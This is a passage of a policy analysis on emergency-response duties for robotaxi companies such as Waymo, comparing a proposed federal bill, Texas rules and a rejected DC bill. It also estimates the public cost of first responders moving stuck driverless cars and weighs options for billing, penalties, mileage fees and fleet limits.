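Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies south of San Francisco, announced a bill on July 28, 2026, that would put firmer duties into federal law. His *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require every company to run an emergency line at all hours and respond to callers within 30 seconds. The duty would begin 90 days after the bill became law. The line would have to let callers coordinate with remote workers who can move, direct or immobilize the car.

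The bill would also let police, firefighters and government agencies at any level send a company an emergency "geofence notice" to keep driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and officials could extend it. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, companies would have two minutes to comply, and a car already inside the area could keep driving only to leave it.

These duties would change little in California. *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), a summary by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, noted that they largely mirror the state's own. The duties would change much more in Texas, where state law prevents Austin from requiring companies to obey its 1,000-foot exclusion zones.

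In the Austin shooting, for example, a notice sent within five minutes of the first 911 call would have bound Waymo before its car blocked the ambulance.

Companies would also have to obey the same emergency orders as human drivers. That might cover the grass fire near Redwood City, where officers told everyone to turn around and the Waymo could not. The rule is demanding because the company would be responsible even if its software classified the officer's instruction as unsafe.

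### One procedure for every car

Mullin's bill would also bring in, though slowly, something close to the single procedure for all robotaxis that Chandler's fire chief wants.

Each company would first have to file a detailed guide for first responders and a short "rescue sheet" for use at the scene. The Department of Transportation would set a uniform format for both and post them on a public website that works on a phone. Within two years of the bill becoming law, the department would also have to set a minimum standard for how responders can:

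- communicate with the company and with people inside the car
- move, disable and tow the car
- tell whether the automated driving system is on

Companies would then have a year to comply, and the department could give them one more year for cars already on the road. So a fire crew might wait four years for the full benefit. The last item could also bring back the outside light that California's DMV dropped from its rules, but the bill leaves that choice to the department.

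### What Mullin's bill leaves out

The bill does not require a company to send anyone to the scene. It would require companies to explain to first responders how to move and tow the cars, which implies that responders will sometimes do this work, but it does not provide payment for their time.

The bill also does little to show how often unplanned stops happen, because companies would not have to report how many they had. It defines an "unplanned stoppage event" more broadly than California does, with no minimum length, but uses the term only to set what the guides must cover.

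NHTSA would probably handle enforcement, because the bill adds its main duties to the list of vehicle safety rules that carry federal civil penalties. The bill gives cities no right to sue, so a city whose dispatchers were left on hold could only complain to NHTSA, which might not act.

Even so, the city's leaders backed the bill. Mayor Daniel Lurie, Fire Chief Dean Crispen, Police Chief Derrick Lew and the heads of both local transportation agencies appeared with Mullin, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026). So did Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. E&E News' *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* presented Lurie's support as notable because he had come into office promoting the city's technology companies.

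On the same day, San Francisco's supervisors also endorsed SB 1246, which requires companies to send someone, so their support for Mullin's bill does not mean they think a phone line is enough. Mullin's bill does not expressly override state law, so the two sets of duties could probably coexist.

The bill does not appear to have had a committee vote. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and Mullin would have to introduce it again.

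### Texas: a license and a plan

Texas already has statewide rules in force. The legislature passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, and the last of the detailed rules took effect on February 27, 2026, according to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a page by the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The department could not enforce the licensing requirement until May 28, so when the Waymo blocked the ambulance in Austin on March 1, Texas had rules but could not yet penalize a company for operating without a license.

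Under these rules, a company that carries passengers or goods in driverless cars needs an authorization from TxDMV and must file a plan with the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police. The Texas Legislature required each plan to specify how firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews should interact with the cars. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) lists further conditions, including insurance and a device that records data for use after a collision.

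The plan requirement is easy to meet. According to the Office of the Texas Governor, an applicant certifies that the state police have received a plan that "generally details" how responders may interact with the car. The certification doesn't show that the plan works on a crowded street at 2 AM. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes Waymo's plan on a list dated February 27, two days before the shooting, but the car still got in the ambulance's way.

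That list contains 18 plans from 16 companies, which is a good argument for the uniform format in Mullin's bill.

TxDMV began enforcement with an online complaint process for "serious public safety concerns" (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026), which gives Austin's officials somewhere to send their complaints. The state's main power is over the authorization that a company must keep to operate commercially without a human driver. The threat of losing it is serious, but a state is unlikely to shut down a whole robotaxi service because one car delayed an ambulance by two minutes.

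Texas police can use a smaller penalty, the traffic citation. The Texas Legislature made the company that holds the authorization responsible for citations when the car is driving itself. This is stricter than California's rule, under which officers can only issue a notice that carries no fine. Still, an ordinary traffic fine would hardly affect a company of Waymo's size, and officers have to find time to write the ticket.

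Neither the licensing requirement nor the plan sets a deadline for answering the phone or makes a company send a roadside crew. Waymo does both in Texas under its own policies.

### The District of Columbia: high fees and a failed bill

The District of Columbia allows companies to test driverless cars only with a person inside who can take over. On May 1, 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the city council's transportation committee, introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026), which would let companies carry passengers without such a person in the car. His cover letter to the bill mentioned recent incidents in which power outages had disabled driverless cars.

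In response to those incidents, the bill would have required each company to submit a "continuity of operations plan" explaining how it would limit the effects on traffic during power cuts, phone network failures and extreme weather. This was the closest the bill came to requiring backup power, but it did not require generators or extra remote staff. Still, to write a serious plan, Waymo would have had to explain before an outage what happens when thousands of requests for help arrive at once.

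A separate plan for first responders had to cover official motorcades and public demonstrations. That was a sensible requirement for Washington, given what had happened to Kamala Harris's motorcade in San Francisco.

The bill would also have required companies to report every quarter how many of their cars someone had to remove physically, and how long each removal took. The city would have published the reports within five business days. But the count combined removals by first responders, the company and anyone else, so it would not have shown how much of the work the city did. The bill would also have let companies keep proprietary information secret, and Waymo has argued in California that its stoppage data is a trade secret.

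### What the fees would have cost

The fees in Allen's first version were far higher than those for a typical license. A company would have paid $1 million to apply, with no refund if the city refused, and another $5 million for a three-year permit. It would also have paid 15 cents for every mile its cars drove. The obvious objection is that these fees are too high, especially for a company smaller than Waymo, because it would owe $6 million before its first paid ride.

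Allen later cut the charges sharply. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), written for the Innovation Majority Institute, a policy group, compares the two versions. The November 9 revision lowered the application fee to $15,000, set the permit fee at $750 per car, and halved the mileage charge.

Each company is limited to 200 cars. By a rough calculation, a fleet of that size would drive nearly 14 million miles a year at the rate of Waymo's fleet in February, or about ten miles for each paid ride.

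| Cost over three years | May version | November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application and permit | $6 million | $165,000 |
| Mileage charge | About $6.2 million | About $3.1 million |
| Total | About $12.2 million | About $3.3 million |
| Cost per paid ride | About $2.90 | About 80 cents |

This assumes that companies would pay the $750 only once per car. A charge of almost $3 a ride could have made robotaxis noticeably more expensive than their competitors, but companies could absorb 80 cents much more easily. So the complaint about cost was reasonable in May but much weaker by November.

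The city could have collected millions of dollars from Waymo, but neither version of the bill would have used the fees to repay firefighters or police for moving cars. The May version would have split the money left after program costs equally between public transit and training for ride-hailing drivers who might lose work. The revision would also have funded services for people with disabilities.

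The November version did give the city more control over remote staff. Its Department of For-Hire Vehicles could have set a minimum ratio of remote workers to cars, a provision California's legislature had removed from SB 1246. Transportation officials could also have ordered a company to stop operating immediately if it posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The committee rejected the bill on November 12, two days after Allen unveiled the revision, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026). Rogers thought paid rides would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed it.

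The existing rule therefore stays, so a car that gets stuck during testing in the District has someone inside who can drive it away. The rule protects first responders better than any of the others, but it keeps driverless taxis out of the city.

### Four questions compared

| Rules | Must the company answer quickly? | Must it send someone? | Must it pay? | Who enforces? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
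| NHTSA's July letter | No | No | No | NHTSA, under its existing powers |
| Mullin's bill (not passed) | Yes, within 30 seconds | No | Federal civil penalties | Probably NHTSA |
| Texas | No set deadline | No | Traffic fines | TxDMV and police |
| District of Columbia bill (rejected) | No set deadline | No | Permit fees, a mileage charge and fines | The city's transportation department |
| California | Yes, within 30 seconds | Yes, from July 2028 | Penalties from July 2028, if a city or county sues and wins | The DMV, and city and county lawyers from July 2028 |

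Lawmakers have been more willing to require companies to answer the phone than to send a crew, probably because a company can answer calls cheaply and from anywhere. Crews have to be near the cars, so the cost rises with every new city. A national requirement to send someone would also have to work on an empty desert highway, a problem that helped defeat California's 10-minute rule. Congress could avoid that problem by requiring immediate dispatch, as California did, and letting each state decide on arrival times.

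## Who pays when a robotaxi fails in the street

Neither California nor Texas makes Waymo repay the public for the time police officers and firefighters spend on its stuck cars, and Mullin's federal bill would not either.

A passenger's fare helps pay for the robotaxi, its electricity and the remote workers. If the car stalls in front of a bus, the people on the bus lose time. Economists call a loss like this, which falls on people outside the transaction, an external cost. External costs make a service look cheaper than it is, and they leave the company with too little reason to prevent the harm. Every car on a busy street imposes some by slowing down the others, but a stuck Waymo can also tie up a police officer, a dispatcher and an ambulance.

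### Who has paid so far

| Cost | Example | Who bore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responders' labor | An officer spent about 30 minutes moving a Waymo at the Redwood City fire | The state, which employs the highway patrol |
| Dispatchers' time | Calls to Waymo took two hours and 36 minutes during the San Francisco blackout | The city |
| Delayed emergencies | An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout | The patient, if the delay did harm |
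| Blocked traffic and transit | A Waymo held up a Muni vehicle for 41 minutes | The riders and the transit agency |
| Towing | A private tow truck collected the Waymo after the Redwood City fire | Waymo |

Towing is the only one of these costs that normally comes with a bill, and Waymo seems to have paid most of it, since its own crews and tow trucks made nearly all the retrievals in the blackout. Nobody sends a bill for the other four, so the people who bore them weren't reimbursed.

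Dispatchers' time gets less attention than takeovers, but it is a regular expense. Calls from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center to Waymo about stuck cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, according to *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarizes a Fast Company investigation. The emergency dispatchers' 31 calls during the blackout averaged only five minutes. The two figures may measure different things, since the traffic center's staff might stay on the line until the car moves. Wilkins also wrote that the 31 calls "went unanswered", which can't be right for all of them, because city staff did reach Waymo that evening.

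Transit riders probably lose more time than anyone. Planetizen's *Driverless Cars Blocking Buses, Traffic in San Francisco* (2023) pointed out that a bus or train can't get around a stalled car as easily as a pedestrian or a smaller vehicle can. If 40 people (a guess) were on the Muni vehicle that waited 41 minutes, they lost 27 hours in total. Even ten riders would have lost nearly seven hours, far more than any officer has spent driving a Waymo away.

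### What half an hour of police time costs

Local News Matters wrote that there is no "easy way to capture the cost" of the roadside assistance that responders have given Waymo. The labor in a single takeover is easy to price, but the total is hard to calculate because nobody outside Waymo knows how many takeovers there have been.

The California Highway Patrol charges $129.39 an hour for an officer on overtime and $1.66 a mile for a patrol car under *Agreement Number 25R125000-0* (2025), a contract to patrol rural roads in Humboldt County. The officer at the Redwood City fire needed about 30 minutes to move the Waymo. At these rates, that time would cost $64.70, and ten miles of driving, which is a guess, would bring the total to about $81.

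Other published rates give similar results. San Francisco pays $133.95 an hour for a police officer's overtime, according to SFMTA's *Mission Bay Transportation Improvement Fund*, a budget presentation on policing events. Riverside County's contract rate for a sheriff's patrol officer is $249.86 an hour, presumably higher because it includes overhead such as supervision and equipment.

| Published rate | Per hour | For 30 minutes |
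| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway patrol officer, overtime, 2024–25 | $129.39 | $65 |
| San Francisco police officer, overtime, 2025–26 | $133.95 | $67 |
| Riverside County patrol officer, 2025–26 | $249.86 | $125 |

The four-hour minimum in the Humboldt contract would make the bill much larger. If an officer reports for a job and works less than four hours, the customer usually still pays for four, or $518. That makes sense for an officer who comes in on a day off, but not for one who was already directing traffic at a fire.

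An officer on patrol earns the same wage whether or not a Waymo gets stuck. When the officer has to deal with one, the public loses the work the officer would otherwise have done, which at a mass shooting may be worth far more than $65.

Delaying a fire crew costs more than delaying one police officer. The state pays fire departments $278.07 an hour for the use of a Type I fire engine, the kind that cities normally use, according to the *July 2026 CFAA Rate Letter* (2026) from California's emergency services office (Cal OES). That rate doesn't include the crew. If each of four firefighters costs as much as a San Francisco police officer on overtime, a ten-minute delay costs about $136 in labor and equipment.

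These are small amounts. At the Riverside rate, the 12 known takeovers would have cost $1,500 altogether, even if each had taken half an hour. If reporters found only one takeover in ten, the total would be $15,000. San Francisco gave Waymo more than 600 parking tickets and other citations in 2024, totaling over $65,000, according to InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars.

Two other kinds of labor probably cost the public much more than the takeovers. If each of Austin's 99 calls about sleeping passengers took two hours of labor, as guessed earlier, they cost about $26,500 at San Francisco's overtime rate. Training probably costs even more, and may be the public's largest labor cost from Waymo's cars. Waymo, which offered its training program at the San Francisco hearing as a way to help the city, says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person. If each session took an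 hour, their time would cost $4.7 million at the same rate. Many of them presumably trained during regular shifts, at lower pay, but even a quarter of that sum would be far more than the takeovers cost.

### The cost of a late ambulance

Firefighters want a driverless car to move as soon as they tell it to because a fire can double in size in one minute, according to a 2023 presentation by the City & County of San Francisco. The city also cited heart attacks, where "time is muscle" because heart muscle dies without blood.

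By a rough calculation, such a delay can cost far more than the officer's labor. Suppose that preventing one death is worth $10 million, a round number close to the values US agencies use when they weigh safety rules. If a blocked ambulance raises the patient's chance of dying by only about 1 in 150,000, the expected cost matches the officer's $65. The expected cost is $1,000 if the increase is 1 in 10,000, and $100,000 if it is 1 in 100.

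Nobody knows which of these numbers fits the real cases. Austin officials concluded that the Waymo on Nueces Street did not affect any patient. San Francisco has not said what happened to the person whose ambulance came 40 minutes late. Most people who call an ambulance are probably not close to death, so most delays do little harm. But in a cardiac arrest, a few minutes can decide whether the patient lives.

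This cost is also the hardest to charge to Waymo. A patient or a bereaved family could sue, but they would have to prove that the patient would have done better if the ambulance had arrived on time, and doctors can rarely be sure of that. Waymo might therefore cause a serious loss without paying for it, and would then have less reason to prevent another.

### When a car with a driver breaks down

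In California, a driver whose car stalls normally has to push it to the curb or call a tow truck, and pays for the tow directly or through insurance or a club such as AAA. If the car blocks traffic, police can order a tow, and the owner pays the towing and storage charges. The same is true of a taxi, except that the taxi company may get the bill.

The public pays for one kind of roadside help. California's Freeway Service Patrol (FSP) sends tow trucks along busy freeways, mostly at rush hour, to help stranded drivers for free. Local agencies hire private companies to run the trucks, as in Ventura County Transportation Commission's *FSP Contract for BEAT 1* (2026). A beat is a stretch of freeway. The service is free because one stalled car can hold up thousands of people, and a driver who had to pay might shop around while the traffic behind got worse.

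Alan Wong's remark about AAA leaves out that California already runs a patrol that gives some drivers free roadside assistance, based only on where they break down. But the patrol uses tow trucks, which have no more urgent job to go to, rather than fire engines. It also works only on freeways, and the DMV has barred Waymo from those in California.

Police officers help stranded drivers on city streets too. They direct traffic around a broken-down car, help push it and call for a tow, without billing the driver for their time. If the public treated Waymo like other motorists, the company would pay for its tows and get some help for free, which is roughly what happens now.

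The comparison is imperfect. A stalled Waymo has no driver to wait with it for a tow truck, and many Waymos can stop at once for the same reason, as they did in the blackout. The Freeway Service Patrol works because breakdowns happen more or less at random, so a few trucks can serve everyone. No public service could afford to keep enough trucks ready in case one company's whole fleet stalls at once.

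Philip Koopman told Fast Company that robotaxis "impose burdens on other road users" that human drivers do not, as Wilkins reported, though he added that the benefits might be larger. Human drivers break down, double-park and block ambulances, but they don't stop a working car in the road and wait for a reply from someone in another state.

Waymo is easier to charge than an ordinary driver. A city that bills motorists has to collect from thousands of people, some of whom can't pay, but it could send Waymo one invoice a month and find most of the cases in the company's own logs.

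### The case for making Waymo pay

Waymo collects the fares, so it should also pay the costs of providing the rides. This applies even if the company does not yet make a profit, just as a restaurant that loses money still has to pay for garbage collection.

Waymo also decides how many cars to run. When the CPUC approved paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, it set "no limit on fleet size", as the city complained in a motion against the decision. If Waymo doubles its fleet, it collects the additional fares, but the city has to respond when more cars get stuck.

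The best argument for making Waymo pay is that it is nearly always the party that could have prevented the harm with the least effort. Lawyers and economists call that party the "cheapest cost avoider" and often want it to bear the cost. Waymo could make its cars send fewer requests at dark signals, charge their batteries before the July 4 fireworks, and keep them away from a shooting. A police officer can only deal with the car after it stops. If Waymo has to pay for the consequences, it has a reason to compare that cost with the cost of prevention.

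More roadside workers would add little to the cost of a ride. Keeping ten more on duty around the clock would cost $84,000 a week if each one costs $50 an hour, which is a guess. Waymo gave 400,000 paid rides a week in February, so that comes to 21 cents a ride.

After the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith wrote that police officers and firefighters in places like Austin and San Francisco were "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars by helping companies develop and run them. Waymo can employ fewer people if police officers move some of its cars. Firefighters also help with development, because each time a car fails at a fire scene, they show Waymo a fault that it would otherwise have had to find in its own tests. Local News Matters similarly described the blackout as research and development that San Franciscans had provided to the company.

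Smith concluded that this contribution "deserves more recognition", but he did not propose billing the companies for it. Governments often subsidize new technology deliberately, and a city might decide that safer streets are worth some officers' time. But California and Texas made that decision for San Francisco and Austin.

Cities generally pay for this work from their general funds and pull staff away from other projects, according to NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide by an association of city transportation officials. The guide also warns that responders will struggle to keep up with training once many companies operate in the same city, each with its own procedures. Training is already the biggest labor cost, and no single company would be responsible for the increase.

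### The case for some public help

When a Waymo blocks an ambulance and an officer is standing next to the car, the officer should move it. Nobody in San Francisco or Austin has seriously argued otherwise. Who pays for the officer's time is a separate question, because a city can help immediately and bill for it later, as a hospital does.

The strongest reason not to bill Waymo is that emergency services help other people without charging them. Firefighters free a driver from a wreck even if the driver caused the crash. Waymo could fairly object if San Francisco charged it for a two-minute takeover but didn't charge a delivery company whose truck blocked the same street for an hour. The city could meet that objection by charging for any commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency response, including ordinary trucks and vans, which may well block more ambulances than robotaxis do.

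Waymo can also point to its crash record, since fewer serious crashes would leave responders more time for stuck cars. The 88% reduction that Michael Magee cited at the San Francisco hearing is the company's own figure, and Waymo's researchers produced the comparisons behind such claims. The figure may still be right, but it depends on which human drivers the researchers chose for comparison and how many minor crashes those drivers failed to report.

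### Do fewer crashes make up for the stuck cars?

If Waymo's figure is correct, a rough estimate of the hours saved is possible. Suppose a serious crash occupies three police officers, four firefighters and two paramedics for an hour, and human drivers have one every five million miles. Both numbers are guesses. In February, Waymo's fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have had three or four serious crashes over that distance. If the San Francisco figure holds elsewhere, Waymo's cars would have avoided about three of them, saving responders about 27 hours of labor a month, or nine hours per crash.

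| Responders' labor per month | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Saved by avoiding three serious crashes | 27 |
| Used by ten takeovers of 30 minutes each | 5 |
| Used by 32 calls about sleeping passengers in Austin and San Francisco | 64 |

Ten takeovers a month is close to the higher of the earlier estimates, which assumed that reporters had found only one in ten. The hours saved on crashes are still several times the hours spent on takeovers, but they don't make up for the hours spent on calls about sleeping passengers. According to Maxwell, Waymo told CNN that it had reduced the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than 50%. That would bring those two cities' calls down to about 32 hours a month, and the total hours saved and spent would be close to even.

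The table leaves out crashes with minor injuries, which are much more common and also bring police and ambulances. Including them would probably make the comparison favor Waymo. But training 35,000 responders for an hour each would offset more than a century of savings at 27 hours a month, though counting minor crashes and a larger fleet would shorten that a great deal.

Fewer crashes save responders hours of work, but they benefit the people who would have been hurt far more. If Waymo's data are right, that benefit is probably larger than all the harm its stuck cars have done. That is a good reason for a city to want robotaxis, but Waymo should still pay to move them, because even a driver who has never had a crash has to pay for a tow.

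### Sending a bill

No city appears to have billed a robotaxi company for first responders' time. San Francisco has come closest, with the cost recovery law that Connie Chan was drafting in July. NACTO recommends that cities prepare for such charges with a fee study that counts the time responders spend on incidents and in training.

Public agencies already bill private companies for police. According to the local news site 48 Hills, San Francisco's 10B program lets businesses hire off-duty officers, and the city designed it so that conventions and sports events would pay for the police they need. The city's code also bars it from waiving some event organizers' payments for additional police or dispatch services. The highway patrol charges private event organizers for traffic control.

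These precedents offer Chan limited support because the customers agreed in advance to pay. The California Highway Patrol's *Reimbursable Services* (2025), a chapter of the patrol's manual, requires a written agreement before officers do any of the work. Waymo's 911 call from the Redwood City fire was close to a request for a hired driver, but no such agreement existed. Chan's law would have to require a company to pay for help it did not order. NACTO lists Texas and Florida among the states that bar cities from regulating robotaxis at all, so Austin probably could not copy the fee.

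Cost recovery also gives Waymo very little reason to change. At $65 per half-hour takeover, Waymo could pay for nearly 1,300 a week before hiring ten more roadside workers would be cheaper. If a city charged only for labor, Waymo would save money by letting police officers keep moving its cars and paying the invoices. To prevent this, a fee for interfering with an emergency would have to be much higher than the cost of the labor, and it would then no longer be cost recovery.

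### Crews, penalties, mileage fees and fleet limits

Requiring companies to send roadside crews, as SB 1246 does from 2028, deals with the problem more directly. Damon Conklin, the lobbyist for California's cities, wrote that the bill would keep taxpayers from bearing the cost of moving stalled cars. That overstates its effect, because taxpayers still pay when a first responder reaches the car before the crew does. But a crew that arrives quickly saves drivers and transit riders from long delays, which paying the city afterward can't do. The main weakness is that a company that employs crews may still have too few during a blackout.

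Penalties can fill that gap, because they can be large enough to reflect the danger of a delay. SB 1246's penalties are a start, although *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) made them sound more automatic than they are, since a city has to sue. The Freeway Service Patrol may offer a better model. Ventura County's contract lets the agency fine a tow company three times its hourly rate, charged by the minute, until a replacement truck is on the road. A robotaxi penalty that grew with every minute an emergency vehicle waited would give Waymo a reason to hurry from the start, whereas the state law gives it 30 minutes.

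Such a penalty would also make Waymo want police officers to do more of the work, because the company would save money whenever an officer moved the car quickly. A city could avoid this by charging a fixed amount for each takeover as well as the charge for time.

A mileage fee suits a different kind of cost, such as lost fuel taxes. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, MIT transportation researcher Awad Abdelhalim calculates that Waymo's cars drove 66.7 million miles in California in 2025 and had a passenger on board only 54% of the time. Gasoline SUVs driving a similar distance would have generated over $2.7 million in fuel taxes, about four cents a mile. He proposes a mileage fee to replace that money and discourage empty driving.

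Abdelhalim's argument is about paying for roads, but the same fee could pay for first responders' training. One cent a mile would have raised $667,000 in California that year. The need for training and planning grows with the number of robotaxis on the street, whether or not any of them gets stuck, so it is fair to spread the cost over every mile. A mileage fee would not discourage failures, because a company whose cars never block an ambulance would pay the same rate as one whose cars do it every week. The District of Columbia's rejected bill had this flaw.

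Fleet limits are the least targeted of these tools. They would reduce the number of stuck cars, but they would also reduce the number of rides and, if Waymo's figures are right, lead to more crashes. On September 14, 2026, San Diego's city council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide whether and how robotaxis may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). A city with that power could set a limit too low just to protect its taxi drivers.

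A limit makes more sense as a condition for growth. The DMV can already restrict the size of a company's fleet, and it could let Waymo add cars only if the company's crews had cleared its stuck cars fast enough. Before the blackout, for example, the state could have asked Waymo to show that it could handle several hundred requests for help at once, and kept the fleet from growing until it did. Waymo would then have had to pay for the extra staff before it collected fares from more cars.
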